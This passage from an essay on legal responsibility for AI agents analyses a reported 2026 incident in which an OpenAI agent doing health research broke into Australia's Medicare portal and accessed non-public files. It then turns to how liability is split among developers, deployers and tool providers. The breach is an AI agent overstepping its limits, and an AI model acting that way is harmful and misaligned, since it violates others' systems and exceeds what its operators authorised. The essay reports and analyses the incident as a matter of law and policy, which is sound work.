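An incident in June 2026 shows how the views apply when one company both builds and runs the system. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal while carrying out a health research task. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*).

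Nobody had promised the Australian government anything, so the views have to apply to what the agent did, not what it said. OpenAI both developed and deployed the agent, so there is no question about which company was behind it. On the view that a machine acts for its owner, OpenAI is responsible because the agent was doing its research, even if OpenAI had not authorised it to break in. Someone who thinks nobody acts through a machine would also hold OpenAI responsible, because it chose to run a capable agent with access to the internet and had a duty to control it.

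Burgess's theory fits the breach less well. The agent forced its way in, which he would call an imposition, and the portal's operators had not agreed to receive anything from it. Under his Downstream Principle, we would still ask how well they had protected their files. That question is useful for improving security, but weak protection doesn't excuse the party that broke in.

Blaming the agent would have achieved nothing, because it owned nothing to compensate Australia with and OpenAI decided whether it ran again. That is true even if the agent found a way in that nobody had suggested to it, which might seem the best example of an AI system acting in its own right. If Australia sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, OpenAI also could not argue under AB 316 that the agent had acted autonomously.

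Matthias's gap does appear if we ask who deserves punishment. Offences of unauthorised access usually require that a person meant to get in and knew he had no permission. If no employee knew what the agent was doing, perhaps nobody committed such an offence, although a human researcher who did the same thing might have. Some people at OpenAI may have been careless, but carelessness is a lesser charge. VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) takes its title from this doubt. Now that such a breach has happened, the next company will find it much harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen one.

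Compensation may be less effective in this case than in the warehouse case. If Australia can't show much financial loss, even strict liability would cost the company very little, and it may have no financial reason to prevent the next breach or to report it quickly. Albanese complained about the delay, and only a duty to report, backed by a penalty, would address that. OpenAI may not have caused all of the delay. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

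### A separate developer, deployer and tool provider

Most companies don't build the models they use. Suppose the furniture shop licenses its model from a developer and rents a scheduler from another firm, and the customer's reminder doesn't arrive. She can't tell what went wrong, and the cause affects who should do something about it.

| What went wrong | Who can explain it | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
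| The model offered the reminder but never used the scheduler | The shop, from its logs, and the developer, from its tests | The developer by training, or the shop by checking replies |
| The shop set the scheduler to the wrong time zone | The shop | The shop |
| The scheduler accepted the message and never sent it | The tool provider | The tool provider, or the shop by changing suppliers |

The customer shouldn't have to find out which of these happened before anyone deals with her complaint. She bought her sofa from the shop and has probably never heard of the other two. The shop chose both suppliers, has contracts with them and holds the records, so it should explain the failure to her, pay whatever she is owed, and then recover the money from a supplier if that supplier was at fault. The Canadian tribunal in Moffatt's case took a similar approach when it held the airline responsible for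 everything on its website. This arrangement doesn't depend on who made the promise, so people who disagree about that can accept it.

If the warehouse fire bankrupts the shop, the neighbours need somebody else to sue. Joint and several liability lets a victim claim the whole amount from any one liable party, which must then seek contributions from the others. The European directive applies this rule where more than one company is liable for the same damage. These can include the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply the same rule across the supply chain behind a frontier AI model. The bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party had substantially altered the model.

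That exception could cause trouble because deployers routinely adapt models with instructions, tools and extra training, and a developer will want to describe all of this as substantial alteration. Instructions about refunds would surely not qualify, while training that removed a model's safeguards probably would. Many cases fall in between, and each could lead to a long argument about whose model it was.

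A victim also has to be able to reach the developer, which may be in another country. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act explains that a foreign developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making its system available there. Here "agent" means a human being or a company.

Sharing the cost can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a court would divide the $1,000,000 equally among the shop, the developer and the tool provider. The $6,000 sensor would then save the three of them $8,000 in expected damages, but only about $2,667 each, so none would buy it alone. They could agree to pay $2,000 each and all save money. That is feasible for three firms that know each other's business, but much harder when a developer has thousands of customers and has never seen the warehouse. It would be better for the law to put most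 of the cost on whoever could have prevented the fire most cheaply.

Contracts between the companies can undo this. A large developer's standard terms may require every shop that uses its model to reimburse it for any damages it has to pay. The shop then carries the whole risk of faults in a model that it can't inspect or retrain, and the developer has less reason to correct them. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would void contracts that force others to reimburse a frontier developer in this way.
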